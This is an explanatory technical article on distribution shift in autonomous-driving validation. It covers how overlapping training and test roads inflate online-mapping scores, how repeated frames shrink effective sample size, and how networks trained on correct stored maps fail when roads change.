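# Distribution shift in autonomous driving: how stored maps and planned routes weaken safety validation

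## What does it mean for driving data to be independent?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes, using data from onboard sensors and, in many designs, a stored map. Developers cannot test such a system on every road and in every traffic situation it will meet, so they test it on a sample of recorded drives, simulated scenes and supervised trips on public roads, and infer how it will behave in general. That inference can be wrong because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested the system on and the data it meets in use. Stored maps and planned routes make distribution shift easy to overlook because they give the system information about particular places, and a good score in those places may be poor evidence of how the system will perform in others.

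### One left turn

The ego vehicle, researchers' term for the car that the driving system controls, is about to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction with traffic lights. Its route, including this left turn, comes from a navigation program, which can use an ordinary standard-definition (SD) map that shows roads and their connections but not lane geometry. OpenStreetMap is a common source of these maps. *SegLocNet* (2025), a method for finding a car's position, uses only OpenStreetMap's roads and buildings, because late updates can leave its other features inconsistent with what the sensors record.

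The car may also carry a high-definition (HD) map, a stored, centimetre-scale map of lanes, boundaries, crossings and traffic rules. Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* that the industry expects an accuracy of 10 to 20 cm, though they know of no official international requirement. An HD map can describe the road more than 200 m ahead and around corners.

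The car must first work out where it is on the map, which is called localization. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) describe in *nuScenes* how they did this for a public research dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. They first built an HD map of lidar points (lidar measures distances with laser pulses). They then located the car to within 10 cm by comparing new lidar scans with the map and tracking the car's motion.

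The next stage is perception, in which the system detects and tracks the oncoming cars and the pedestrian on the crossing. It can use the stored map as a map prior, which means information that supplements its sensors. For example, the map shows where the road is, and cars are more likely to be there than on the pavement. Some systems don't use a stored map and instead predict the nearby layout from current sensor data, which is called online mapping.

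The prediction stage then estimates where other road users will go. An oncoming car in a straight-on lane, for example, will probably go straight on. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) credits HD maps with large gains in accuracy because they confine predictions to plausible paths. The gain depends on precise localization, because a car that misplaces itself by a lane will also assign other vehicles to the wrong lanes.

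In planning, the system combines all this into a path for the ego vehicle. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the planner as using the HD map again, this time directly, along with the outputs of perception and prediction. The planner also uses the route, which determines which exit to take from the junction. Control, the last stage, turns the path into steering and braking. The map and route normally affect control only through the path.

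The HD map can therefore enter at four of the five stages, and a mistake in it can affect more than one of them. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (He, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sharp bend just over the top of a hill. The cameras cannot see the bend, but a correct map lets the car slow down early. A wrong map can lead to an unsafe plan there, and the cameras cannot correct the mistake.

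Many research planners are now end-to-end, meaning developers train the stages together, from sensor data to planned path, but the stages still exist. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines planners including UniAD, which has a tracker, a map encoder, a motion forecaster and a planner.

### Training, validation and deployment

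Training means adjusting a model's parameters on example data. Deployment means use on the road. Validation has two meanings. In machine learning, a validation set is data that developers hold back for tuning, and a separate test set provides the final score. *Driv3R* (2024) gives the official nuScenes split as 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. In safety engineering, validation means showing that the finished system is fit for its intended conditions. Safety claims rest on validation in the engineering sense, but much of the evidence comes from held-back data.

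Those intended conditions make up the operational design domain, or ODD, which might set limits on rain, wind or road type. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety guarantees no longer hold outside the ODD, and that a system can have problems inside it too. For example, a rare traffic sign may belong to the ODD but appear too seldom in the training data for the model to learn it. An ODD defines which conditions are allowed but not how often each one occurs, so two fleets with the same ODD can meet quite different mixes of traffic.

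In an open-loop test, one of two kinds of planner test, the tester feeds the planner a recorded drive and compares each planned path with the recorded one. No car follows the planned paths, so a planning mistake doesn't change the next frame. If the planner would have cut a left turn short and ended up facing a kerb, the next frame still shows the view from the recorded car, halfway round the turn and on course.

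In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, so its actions determine what it encounters next. Xiong and colleagues run such tests in a simulator called NeuroNCAP. A controller and a model of the vehicle's motion use the planned path to move the ego vehicle forward, a neural renderer produces the sensor data for the new position, and the planner plans again. When they added a monitor that braked the car to a standstill whenever it estimated a high collision risk, UniAD's collision rate in deliberately dangerous scenarios fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. An open-loop test could not have measured this reduction, because braking cannot change recorded data.

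### The three assumptions

Developers often assume, as Hodge and colleagues note, that training, test and run-time data are all i.i.d.: independent and identically distributed, or in other words drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. For validation this comes down to three assumptions, and any one of them can fail while the others hold:

1. Test samples are independent of training samples.
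2. Test samples are independent of each other.
3. Tests and deployment share one distribution.

Test data should be independent of the training data, but it should resemble deployment as closely as possible. Suppose a developer trains in Phoenix, tests by replaying the training drives, and deploys in Phoenix. The test conditions match deployment, but the score is useless because the system was trained on every test case. If the developer tests in a Norwegian winter instead, the test data is independent of the training data, but the score doesn't measure how well the system drives in Phoenix.

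Training data doesn't have to resemble the test data for the test score to be valid. If the two differ, the system will probably perform worse, but a sound test will detect that.

Separate drives on the same road may be independent for one test but not for another. Two trips through a junction in different weeks have different traffic, so they may well count as two samples for a test of pedestrian detection. For a test of online mapping they are very nearly one sample, because the lanes have not moved. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) describes this problem in nuScenes, which was divided by time and not by place, so roughly 80% of the validation samples lie within 5 m of a training sample. Repeat visits reflect deployment for a fleet that will never leave those streets, but a claim about new streets needs test streets that are absent from the training data.

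### From test score to deployment risk

Write f for the trained system, X for everything it takes in at one moment (images, lidar, map, route) and Y for the correct output. A loss function ℓ measures how bad the output f(X) is when Y is correct; in the simplest case it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The deployment risk is the expected loss:

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from the deployment distribution

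Nobody can compute R, because nobody has the deployment distribution to hand. What a tester can compute is the average loss over n test samples:

T = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(X₁), Y₁) + … + ℓ(f(Xₙ), Yₙ)]

*Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from the French computer-science laboratory LORIA, gives the conditions under which T estimates the risk. If the samples are i.i.d. and independent of the training sample, T converges to the risk as n grows, by the law of large numbers. If the test sample depends on the training sample, T is no longer an estimate of the risk. The tester must therefore keep the test data out of both training and tuning.

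It helps to split the error of T into parts. Let S be the expected loss on fresh samples from the test distribution. Let M be the average value T would take over many test sets gathered in the same way, with f held fixed. Then

T − R = (T − M) + (M − S) + (S − R)

The middle term, M − S, is zero when test samples are independent of training samples. It usually turns negative under data leakage, when a model receives information, in training or as input, that lets it score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Adding test samples does not help, because the leak inflates the scores on those too.

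T − M is the error due to chance in which test samples were drawn. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the n test samples are independent, and more slowly if they repeat one another.

S − R is zero when tests and deployment share a distribution. When their distributions differ, more testing under the old conditions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. For example, Caesar and colleagues picked the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes by hand for being interesting, with dense traffic, rare vehicles and risky behaviour. This makes the dataset useful for research, but an average over its scenes is not a failure rate for ordinary driving.

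In closed loop, the deployment distribution depends on f, because a planner that brakes late gets into situations that a cautious one never encounters. A software update can therefore change R even if nothing on the road changes.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Deployment can differ from testing in more than one way, and Hodge and colleagues give the standard definitions. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the distribution of correct outputs for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

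Suppose a developer tests in a city where most junctions are right-angled, then expands to a town with many roundabouts. The HD map is accurate in both places and the right way to take a roundabout is the same, but roundabouts come up more often in the town. Say the system fails at 1% of right-angled junctions and 10% of roundabouts. If roundabouts make up 5% of the test cases, the measured failure rate is 1.45%. If they make up 40% of cases in the new town, the failure rate there is 4.6%.

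Under concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. For example, suppose the road authority repaints a left-turn lane as straight-on only, but the stored map still has the old arrow. The map input is unchanged, but the correct response to it is now different.

The right name for this shift depends on what counts as the input. If the cameras pick up the new arrow, the full input has changed, and the shift can be called covariate shift because a once-rare combination of old map and new paint has become common. If a lorry is covering the arrow, or the planner takes lane rules from the map alone, it is concept shift.

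A tester who already has enough results for roundabouts can adjust for a covariate shift by reweighting them, as in the sum above. Reweighting cannot fix a concept shift, because the old results for the repainted lane are wrong and someone has to find out what the correct response is now.

### How much is a repeated frame worth?

The assumption that test samples are independent of each other gets less attention than the other two, perhaps because driving logs contain so many frames. Each nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and has two annotated frames per second, so a car that waits at a red light for the whole scene contributes 40 almost identical samples. Such scenes are not rare. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* finds the correlation between samples most evident near intersections, where cars stop or move slowly, and Caesar and colleagues report that most of their data come from intersections.

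Statisticians know the problem from medical and educational studies, where patients share a doctor or students share a class. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, state the extreme case: if all the subjects in a cluster are identical, measuring more than one of them gains nothing. For the cases in between, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a correction called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of samples by it gives the effective sample size:

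effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of frames per drive. The correlation r is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between drives.

If 6,000 frames come from 150 drives of 40 frames each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5. Since 6,000 / 20.5 is about 293, the frames estimate the average about as precisely as 293 independent frames would. The table shows how the result changes for other values of r, with the approximate 95% margin of error around a measured failure rate of 5%.

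| Assumed r | Design effect | Effective frames | Margin around 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,000 | ±0.6 points |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 1,224 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 293 | ±2.5 points |
| 1 | 40 | 150 | ±3.5 points |

The correlation of r = 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value could be much higher or lower. In Littenberg and MacLean's survey of 73 medical practices, the median correlation was 0.0185. Frames half a second apart surely have more in common than two patients of one doctor, but r measures the correlation between the scores, not between the images. A score for lane layout probably varies little within a drive, whereas a detector may miss a pedestrian in one frame and find the same pedestrian in the next. Still, even r = 0.1 would reduce the effective sample to a fifth of the nominal one.

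These numbers are close to those of the nuScenes validation set, which has 6,019 annotated frames from 150 scenes. Xiong and colleagues treat the frames as strongly correlated, so they resample whole scenes rather than single frames to judge how far chance could move their results. This way they don't have to guess r. Resampling by scene may still overstate the amount of independent data, since the full dataset's 1,000 scenes come from just 84 driving logs, about twelve scenes per log, and two scenes from one log can share a day, a car and a street. Failure rates per mile may have the same problem when most of the miles cover the same few roads.

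## What goes wrong when test roads are also training roads?

The teams that released the first large driving datasets split them with moving objects in mind. In nuScenes, all frames of a 20-second scene go into the same training, validation or test set. This stops a parked lorry from appearing in a training frame and then, half a second later, in a test frame. But a later drive down the same street can go into a different set.

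In *StreamMapNet*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) accept training and validation sets that share roads for object detection, because traffic changes between drives, but reject them for online mapping, because the lanes stay the same. They warn that a model could memorize which map belongs to which location, then score very well on the validation set and fail completely on new roads. Researchers in online mapping had nevertheless adopted the official splits of nuScenes and of Argoverse 2, a dataset of 1,000 drives in six US cities.

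Even for objects, splitting by drive may leave near-copies of an image in both the training and test data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, repeats advice to separate the two sets by place and feature as well as by time. It also describes a way to find near-copies by comparing perceptual hashes, which are short codes that barely change when an image changes slightly.

### How a model can recall a road

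*Localization Is All You Evaluate* distinguishes two ways for a car to get a map of its surroundings. In online map retrieval, the car finds its position in a stored map and looks up the lanes there. In online map estimation, which is the intended task of online mapping, the car produces a map without using a stored one. However, a model tested on its training roads can score well by doing something close to retrieval.

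During training, the model receives camera images from one spot along with the correct map, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to bring its output closer to that map. Anything in the images that predicts the map helps, including lane paint and kerbs, but also a shopfront that exists only at that spot. If a validation frame comes from 3 m further along the same lane, the shopfront is in view again, and the model can output the map that went with it, shifted slightly. In effect, the model has stored a map in its parameters, where engineers cannot easily read or correct it.

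A model tested on roads from its training data can correctly predict parts of the map that it cannot see. One study trained MapTR, which predicts map elements from a single set of camera images, on the original nuScenes split. In one validation frame, the model drew a branch leading to a parallel road, although the branch was not visible in any image, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. MapTR doesn't use earlier frames, so it could not have seen either of them a moment before. The same model missed both when it was trained on data from other areas. Single examples can mislead, though. In a similar case from Argoverse 2, the researchers note that the model may have inferred a hidden divider from the width of the road and the annotators' usual practice.

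### How mAP scores a predicted map

Online mapping papers report mean average precision (mAP), usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The model outputs lines and polygons, each with a confidence value, in three classes: lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. The tester compares predicted and real elements using the Chamfer distance. To calculate it, the tester averages the distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other, does the same in the opposite direction, and combines the two averages.

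A prediction counts as correct if its Chamfer distance to a real element is below a threshold τ. The tester works through the predictions from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real elements found so far). Average precision, AP, is the precision averaged over the levels of recall. If C is the set of classes and T the set of thresholds, then

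mAP = (1 / (|C| · |T|)) · Σ AP(c, τ), summed over every class c in C and every threshold τ in T

The thresholds are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m for the usual 60 × 30 m area around the car. A predicted kerb with a Chamfer distance of 0.7 m fails the first threshold and passes the other two. Testers use 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m for a larger 100 × 50 m area, so scores at the two ranges are not directly comparable.

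A map can have a high mAP and still be unsafe to drive by. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) points out that the Chamfer distance ignores the order of points, so a line can count as correct even if it connects the right points in the wrong order. mAP also gives a kerb right in front of the car the same weight as one 25 m away.

### How far do scores fall on separate roads?

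To measure the effect of the overlap, *Localization Is All You Evaluate* introduced geographically disjoint splits, in which training and test samples come from different places. The researchers created the first, Near Extrapolation, by dividing each city into areas by hand. They gave each set a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial streets, and in nuScenes they also balanced weather and time of day. The share of validation samples within 5 m of a training sample fell from 79.4% to 0.9% in nuScenes and from 45.0% to zero in Argoverse 2.

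They then trained and tested existing models on both the old and the new splits. With the new splits, the test score of MapTRv2, the successor to MapTR, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. The original nuScenes test set overlaps with the training data by 85.5%, even more than the validation set does. Across all the models that predict lines and polygons, the average drop was more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. Adding lidar barely changed the drop. Argoverse 2 has less overlap in its original split, and it covers about 17 km² of road surroundings compared with 5 km² for nuScenes, so its models have more varied roads to learn from.

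Another experiment in the study is harder to explain without memorization. Researchers normally train on the two annotated frames per second in nuScenes, but the dataset also records the car's position for the frames in between, which is enough to look up the correct map. The study used these to train MapTRv2 on four times as many frames, with a similar number of training steps. This raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the separated roads. The additional frames show the same streets from slightly different positions, so they help mainly when the test is on those streets.

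The study's second kind of split, Far Extrapolation, is a form of spatial cross-validation, a method that ecologists and geographers use for the same problem. The tester cuts the map into blocks, trains on some and tests on the rest, then repeats this with different test blocks and averages the scores. A single test area might happen to be easy or hard, so averaging makes the result depend less on which area is chosen.

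On these splits, which the paper describes as city-wise, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 mAP on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. The nuScenes figure is not quite a score for unseen cities. Both of its test areas consist of districts of Singapore, and the training data always includes Boston and another part of Singapore. The Argoverse 2 splits do hold out whole cities, and there the score varied from 40.5 to 48.8 depending on which ones. (Whether a planner can move to a new city is a separate question, which comes up later.)

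### Recalled places or unfamiliar shapes?

The whole drop should not be attributed to models recalling places from training. A new neighbourhood also has junctions and bends of unfamiliar shapes, and a model may do badly on those even if it hasn't memorized any places. Hubbertz and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by measuring each validation sample's distance to the nearest training sample, and how much its road layout differed from the most similar layout anywhere in the training set. The two measures had a correlation of 0.72 on the original nuScenes split, so simply comparing near and far samples would not separate the effects of distance and road layout.

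They therefore selected near samples (within 5 m of a training sample) and far samples so that both groups had equally familiar layouts. They measured error with the Fréchet distance, which, unlike the Chamfer distance, accounts for the order of points. On nuScenes, the median error of MapTRv2 was about 25% higher in the far group. The increase was between 24% and 57% for the three other models they tested, and on Argoverse 2 it ranged from 7% to 22% across all four. Recognizing the place therefore helps the models, some much more than others.

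Familiar layouts seem to matter at least as much as distance. Across all validation samples, MapTRv2's error correlated more strongly with the unfamiliarity of the layout (0.57) than with distance (0.38). However, the matched comparison may understate recall. Far samples rarely have an almost exact match in the training set, so the matching probably discards many of the near samples with the most recognizable layouts.

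The distinction affects the remedy, but it doesn't make the original score a valid estimate of performance on new roads. If unfamiliar shapes cause much of the error, developers need more varied roads in the training data. Hubbertz and colleagues found some support for this when they kept only one training sample from each group with almost identical layouts. The score rose slightly for most splits, whereas removing the same number of samples at random never improved it.

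### One model inside and outside its training area

One weakness of comparing scores on two splits is that the scores come from models trained on different data. Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *AerialFusionMapNet* by keeping the original nuScenes split and sorting its validation scenes by location. Their model combines images from the car's cameras with an aerial photograph of the same place. For each frame, they calculated the percentage of the area around the car that the training data covered, then averaged these percentages over the scene. They classed a scene as inside the training area if the average was at least 80%, outside if it was at most 20%, and mixed otherwise.

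| Validation scenes | Frames at 60 × 30 m | mAP | Frames at 100 × 50 m | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside training area | 5,295 | 87.2 | 5,536 | 90.1 |
| Mixed | 441 | 62.8 | 281 | 36.1 |
| Outside training area | 283 | 54.0 | 202 | 39.3 |
| All | 6,019 | 84.4 | 6,019 | 87.5 |

The gap doesn't show in the overall scores of 84.4 and 87.5 because around nine in ten frames are inside the training area. The aerial photographs probably make the gap larger than it would be with cameras alone. A camera image of a junction changes with the traffic and the light, but the model receives exactly the same aerial photograph of that junction in training and validation.

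The groups outside the training area are also small, with roughly seven scenes at short range and five at long range, assuming about 40 frames per scene. The short-range score of 54.0 is still believable, because a version of the model trained and tested on separate roads scored 54.7. At long range, the corresponding version scored 53.0, well above 39.3, so the five scenes may just be hard ones. Lengerer and colleagues, however, treat the long-range gap as a sign of bias from reused locations and advise against using it as a benchmark.

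### Distance or shared area?

Papers report different overlap figures for the same dataset because they measure overlap differently. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* counts the samples within 5 m of a training sample. Yuan and colleagues draw a circle of 30 m radius around each position of the car and calculate how much of the validation area is also in the training area. By this measure, the overlap is 85% for nuScenes (0.79 of 0.92 km²) and 54% for Argoverse 2.

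Two cars 8 m apart in opposite lanes have much the same view of a junction. This counts as overlap by shared area but not under the 5 m rule. However, shared area counts a street only once, even if hundreds of test frames come from it, so it is a weaker guide to how much the overlap affects the average score. The two measures can give very different results. Yuan and colleagues adopted a nuScenes split that Roddick and Cipolla had published in 2020, which still has an overlap of 11% by shared area. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) puts the overlap of the same split at 2.1% under the 5 m rule.

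For online mapping, shared area is the more cautious measure of overlap, since the models predict road up to 30 m ahead and behind. The remaining overlap may not matter much in practice. When *Localization Is All You Evaluate* removed from its own nuScenes split every validation and test sample within 60 m of a training sample, MapTRv2's scores changed by less than half a point.

### Which splits do current papers use?

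The original split was still common in late 2025. *DAMap* (2025) used it for its main results, and Gao and Jiang (2025), in *PolyMap*, observed that most methods still did. Papers from 2026 are more careful. *D2HDMap* (2026) uses the StreamMapNet split, as do Lengerer and colleagues for their main results. *ReSMap* (2026), from November, reports 84.9 mAP on the original split but warns that the overlap may exaggerate how well the model generalizes, and also reports results on separate roads.

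Zheng and colleagues use Near Extrapolation as their default split and also report results on the other two, so readers can compare the same methods across all three. The table shows the methods' validation scores at 60 × 30 m.

| Method | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, StreamMapNet split | nuScenes, Near | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, StreamMapNet split | Argoverse 2, Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
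| MapLightning | 77.7 | 45.8 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 63.3 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 40.3 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| DAMap | 62.8 | – | 25.5 | 69.4 | – | 49.7 |
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | – | 26.7 | 67.4 | – | 53.1 |

Two splits that both separate training roads from test roads can still give quite different scores, partly because their training data differ. Hubbertz and colleagues also found that MapTRv2 scored higher on the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes (28.5 mAP) than on Near Extrapolation (25.0 mAP), which they attribute to the more varied road layouts in the StreamMapNet split's training set. A score on "separate roads" therefore means little unless the paper names the split.

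The two groups that proposed these splits also disagree about whether to have a test set besides the validation set. Yuan and colleagues see no point in one, because the maps are public and anyone could train on them. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* calls a separate test set essential, since developers tune their models on the validation set. A dataset with hidden test maps would satisfy both groups. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) have released maps and recordings from Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen, and are holding back their maps of Stuttgart for future leaderboards.

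### Did the old split pick the wrong methods?

If the overlap inflated every score by the same amount, researchers could still have used the original split to choose between methods. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* found that the ranking of methods was mostly unchanged on the new splits. Zheng and colleagues' results are similar in that MapLightning comes first on every split.

Smaller differences are less reliable. MapTracker's lead over MapTRv2 on nuScenes shrinks from 14.6 points to 0.8 under Near Extrapolation, and on Argoverse 2 it becomes a slight deficit. DAMap beats MapTRv2 on both original splits but trails it on both separated ones. Differences in training may explain part of this, because most original-split scores come from each method's own paper, whereas Zheng and colleagues retrained these models for Near Extrapolation. The overlap can also hide progress. MapLightning beats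 MapTracker by only 1.6 points on the original nuScenes split but by 7.8 on Near Extrapolation.

Conclusions about why a method works have held up less well. On the original nuScenes split, training MapTRv2 to also estimate depth raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8. When *Localization Is All You Evaluate* repeated the experiment with separate training and test roads, depth estimation alone gave no significant improvement. A developer who relied on the original result might work on a component that mainly helps on roads in the training data.

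### Matching the split to the claim

Splitting by drive is still standard practice for object detection, and Zheng and colleagues use the original nuScenes split when they test their model on that task. A claim about online mapping on new streets in a familiar city needs to be tested on held-out streets from the same city, as in Near Extrapolation. If the claim is about new cities, whole cities need to be held out, preferably several in turn, and the worst result is worth reporting along with the average.

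Testing online mapping on training roads can also be right if the fleet will never leave them, because recognizing the streets is then useful. Comparing the model with an ordinary HD map would still make sense, because the model is partly retrieving stored roads, and engineers can inspect and correct an HD map much more easily than a network's parameters. The test drives should include streets whose layout has changed since training, because the model may reproduce the old layout.

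## What happens when the stored map no longer matches the road?

An online-mapping network that has memorized its training roads may draw a junction as it looked before the road authority rebuilt it. A stored map can be outdated in the same way, because it also records the road at one moment. Researchers nevertheless train networks to use a stored map alongside camera images, hoping the networks will keep what is still correct and fix the rest. Roads that have really changed are rare, so it is hard to test whether this works on them.

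### How often do roads change?

*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) counted map changes across whole cities using five months of drives by the test fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company. Lambert and Hays divided each city's map into 30 × 30 m tiles and looked for permanent changes to pedestrian crossings and lane geometry, such as a removed lane or a repainted line. Over the five months, about 7 in 1,000 tiles changed in Pittsburgh, the city with the most change, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto.

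These rates cover city streets but not highways, and only tiles the fleet visited at least five times. They also leave out cones, barriers and other temporary changes, which are far more frequent in cities. Lambert and Hays think the car's object detector should handle those, but construction zones have led to recalls.

A route of 100 tiles is about 3 km long. If each tile has a 0.007 chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance that the route contains at least one change is

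1 − (1 − 0.007)^100 ≈ 0.50

So if the map were five months old and changes were independent, about half of such routes would contain a change. But a crew that repaints a street usually alters a chain of lane segments, and Lambert and Hays observed that lane changes often run for tens or hundreds of metres. If every change covered five tiles in a row, or 150 m, the average route would still have 0.7 changed tiles, but only about one route in seven would have any, and those routes would have around five each. The table applies both calculations to all six cities.

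| City | Changed tiles per 1,000 in five months | Routes with a change, if tiles change independently | Routes with a change, if changes come in runs of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 | 49% | 13% |
| Detroit | 5.6 | 43% | 11% |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 | 37% | 9% |
| Miami | 3.8 | 32% | 8% |
| Austin | 0.9 | 9% | 2% |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 | 7% | 1% |

Clustering also reduces a tester's effective sample size, because 100 changed tiles may come from only 20 separate roadworks.

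Cars in the fleet encountered changes less often than the tile rates suggest. Lambert and Hays estimate one encounter per 18,124 tile entries, or roughly one every 540 km. The rate is presumably lower because the fleet passed through the same tiles many times and someone corrected the map soon after the first sighting. Their upper bound for all US driving is still 9.5 billion encounters a year, although it assumes that highways change as often as city streets.

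They also trained networks to detect changes by comparing camera images with the stored map. Real changes were too rare for training, so they made artificial ones, for example by deleting a crossing from a correct map. Their best network reached 84% accuracy on artificial changes but averaged 73% over real changed and unchanged views, where guessing gives 50%. Another network, which received the map but no sensor data, also reached 84% on artificial changes but only 54% on real ones. It had no way to compare the map with the road, so it must have learned what a tampered map looks like.

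### How a network takes in a stored map

*Mind the map!* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents MapEX, one of the simpler designs, which builds on MapTRv2. MapTRv2 uses no stored map. It first turns the camera images into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. A decoder then starts with a fixed set of queries, which are lists of numbers learned in training. Each query stands for a point on a possible map element. Layer by layer, the decoder updates the queries with information from the grid. It then converts them into coordinates and a class, such as lane divider, or marks them as background.

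MapEX fills some of these places with the stored map. It puts 20 evenly spaced points along each stored line and makes one query for each point. The first two numbers in the query are the point's coordinates, the next three give its class, and the rest are zeros. Ordinary learned queries fill the remaining places, so the network can still find elements that the map lacks. The decoder therefore starts from the old map and uses the camera features to correct it.

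During training, an algorithm pairs each predicted element with a true one, and the loss measures how far apart they are. Sun and colleagues fix some of these pairs in advance. If a stored element is displaced from its true counterpart by less than 1 m on average, the prediction that starts from the stored element is always paired with that counterpart. They added this rule because the network did not always learn to use the map. In one experiment, they gave it perfectly accurate road boundaries, but without the rule it scored below 80 on them in two of three runs.

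### Why correct training maps teach copying

If developers train a network only with up-to-date maps, the stored map matches the true road layout in every example. A network that copies the map therefore has zero loss, and further training does not teach it how a moved kerb appears in the sensor data. This is data leakage, because the input contains the answer. When the road changes, the network still outputs the stored map, even though it no longer matches the true layout.

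Researchers try to keep networks from copying the stored map by damaging maps during training, so that copying leads to mistakes. To imitate outdated maps, Sun and colleagues deleted half of the pedestrian crossings and lane dividers, added some false crossings and warped the maps slightly. The network scored 61.4 mAP with cameras alone, 73.3 with the outdated map alone and 85.9 with both. When they left about half of the maps undamaged, the score rose to 85.9 with the map alone and 93.1 with both.

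The network clearly combined the two sources, but some of its high score comes from copying the map. The artificial damage warped road boundaries slightly but never removed them, and the network scored 99.1 on boundaries with the outdated maps, compared with 62.4 with cameras alone. Sun and colleagues also used the standard nuScenes validation set, where most roads also appear in the training data. Their artificial damage may not resemble the changes road authorities make to streets.

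### A 2020 map on 2023 roads

In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024) were able to test this on real changes because they worked at Nuro, a self-driving company that had kept its old maps. They compared its 2020 and 2023 maps to find places where the road had changed so much that Nuro had needed to collect new data there. They selected 1,240 scenes of 30 seconds each that Nuro's vehicles had recorded at these places after the changes. The network received the new camera and lidar data along with the 2020 map, and the 2023 map served as the correct answer.

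As in MapEX, the stored map supplied the decoder's starting queries. Bateman and colleagues trained 25 versions of the network on a separate set of more than 13,700 scenes, using different artificial errors in the stored map. They deleted, duplicated or mislabelled map elements, and moved single points or whole elements. They also shifted and rotated the entire map, as if the car had misjudged its position, and in some versions warped it so that neighbouring lines moved together. The table shows six of the versions, with scores on the 0–100 scale, so the paper's 0.824 appears as 82.4.

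| Maps in training | mAP with artificial errors | mAP with real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.8 | 82.4 |
| Small errors of most kinds | 99.3 | 85.7 |
| The same, with larger position errors (0.5 m and 0.5°) | 99.4 | 86.5 |
| The same, with elements shifted by about 2 m | 87.8 | 81.1 |
| The same, with 80% of elements deleted | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| All elements deleted | 65.8 | 69.5 |

The network trained on unaltered maps copied the stored map and did not use its sensor data, so its score of 82.4 on real changes is essentially the score of the 2020 map itself. Training on maps with small errors added raised the score on artificial errors from 89.8 to 99.3, more than nine-tenths of the way to 100. On real changes, the same training raised the score from 82.4 to 85.7, less than a fifth of the way.

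The best of the 25 versions scored 86.5. Even that may be slightly too high, because Bateman and colleagues compared all the versions on the same real scenes, so the best one may have come first partly by chance. Warping the map seems closest to real roadworks, in which kerbs and lanes move together, but the best version with extra warping scored only 86.2.

In example scenes, a network trained with small errors could correct minor changes, such as a reshaped driveway or kerb. But it mostly reproduced the old layout where the road authority had added medians to an intersection or built a new road.

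A developer who validated this network only with artificial errors would report 99.3, and testing on more artificial maps would not remove the error in that figure (S − R in the first section).

### Why the average hides the changed lane

Every one of the 1,240 scenes contained a change, yet a network that corrected nothing scored 82.4. This is possible because most of the elements in any one frame had stayed the same. If a share c of the elements has changed, and the network scores U on unchanged elements and C on changed ones, its average is roughly

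(1 − c) · U + c · C

If two of a junction's 40 map elements have changed, a network that scores 99 on the unchanged elements and 0 on the changed ones averages about 94. If only one frame in 100 shows such a junction and the rest show no changes, failing on every changed element, which could include a new median in the car's path, lowers the overall score by just 0.05 points. mAP does not combine scores in exactly this way, but the effect is similar.

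In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) scored changed and unchanged map elements separately. They took correct maps from the *Trust, but Verify* dataset, edited them by hand into plausible older versions and labelled every edit. For the final test, they used real outdated maps from the same dataset and drew the missing up-to-date maps. One of their networks scored 77.5 mAP overall, with 79.0 on unchanged elements and 14.7 on changed ones. The 14.7 may slightly understate the network's accuracy, because a prediction counted only if the network also labelled the element correctly as changed or unchanged.

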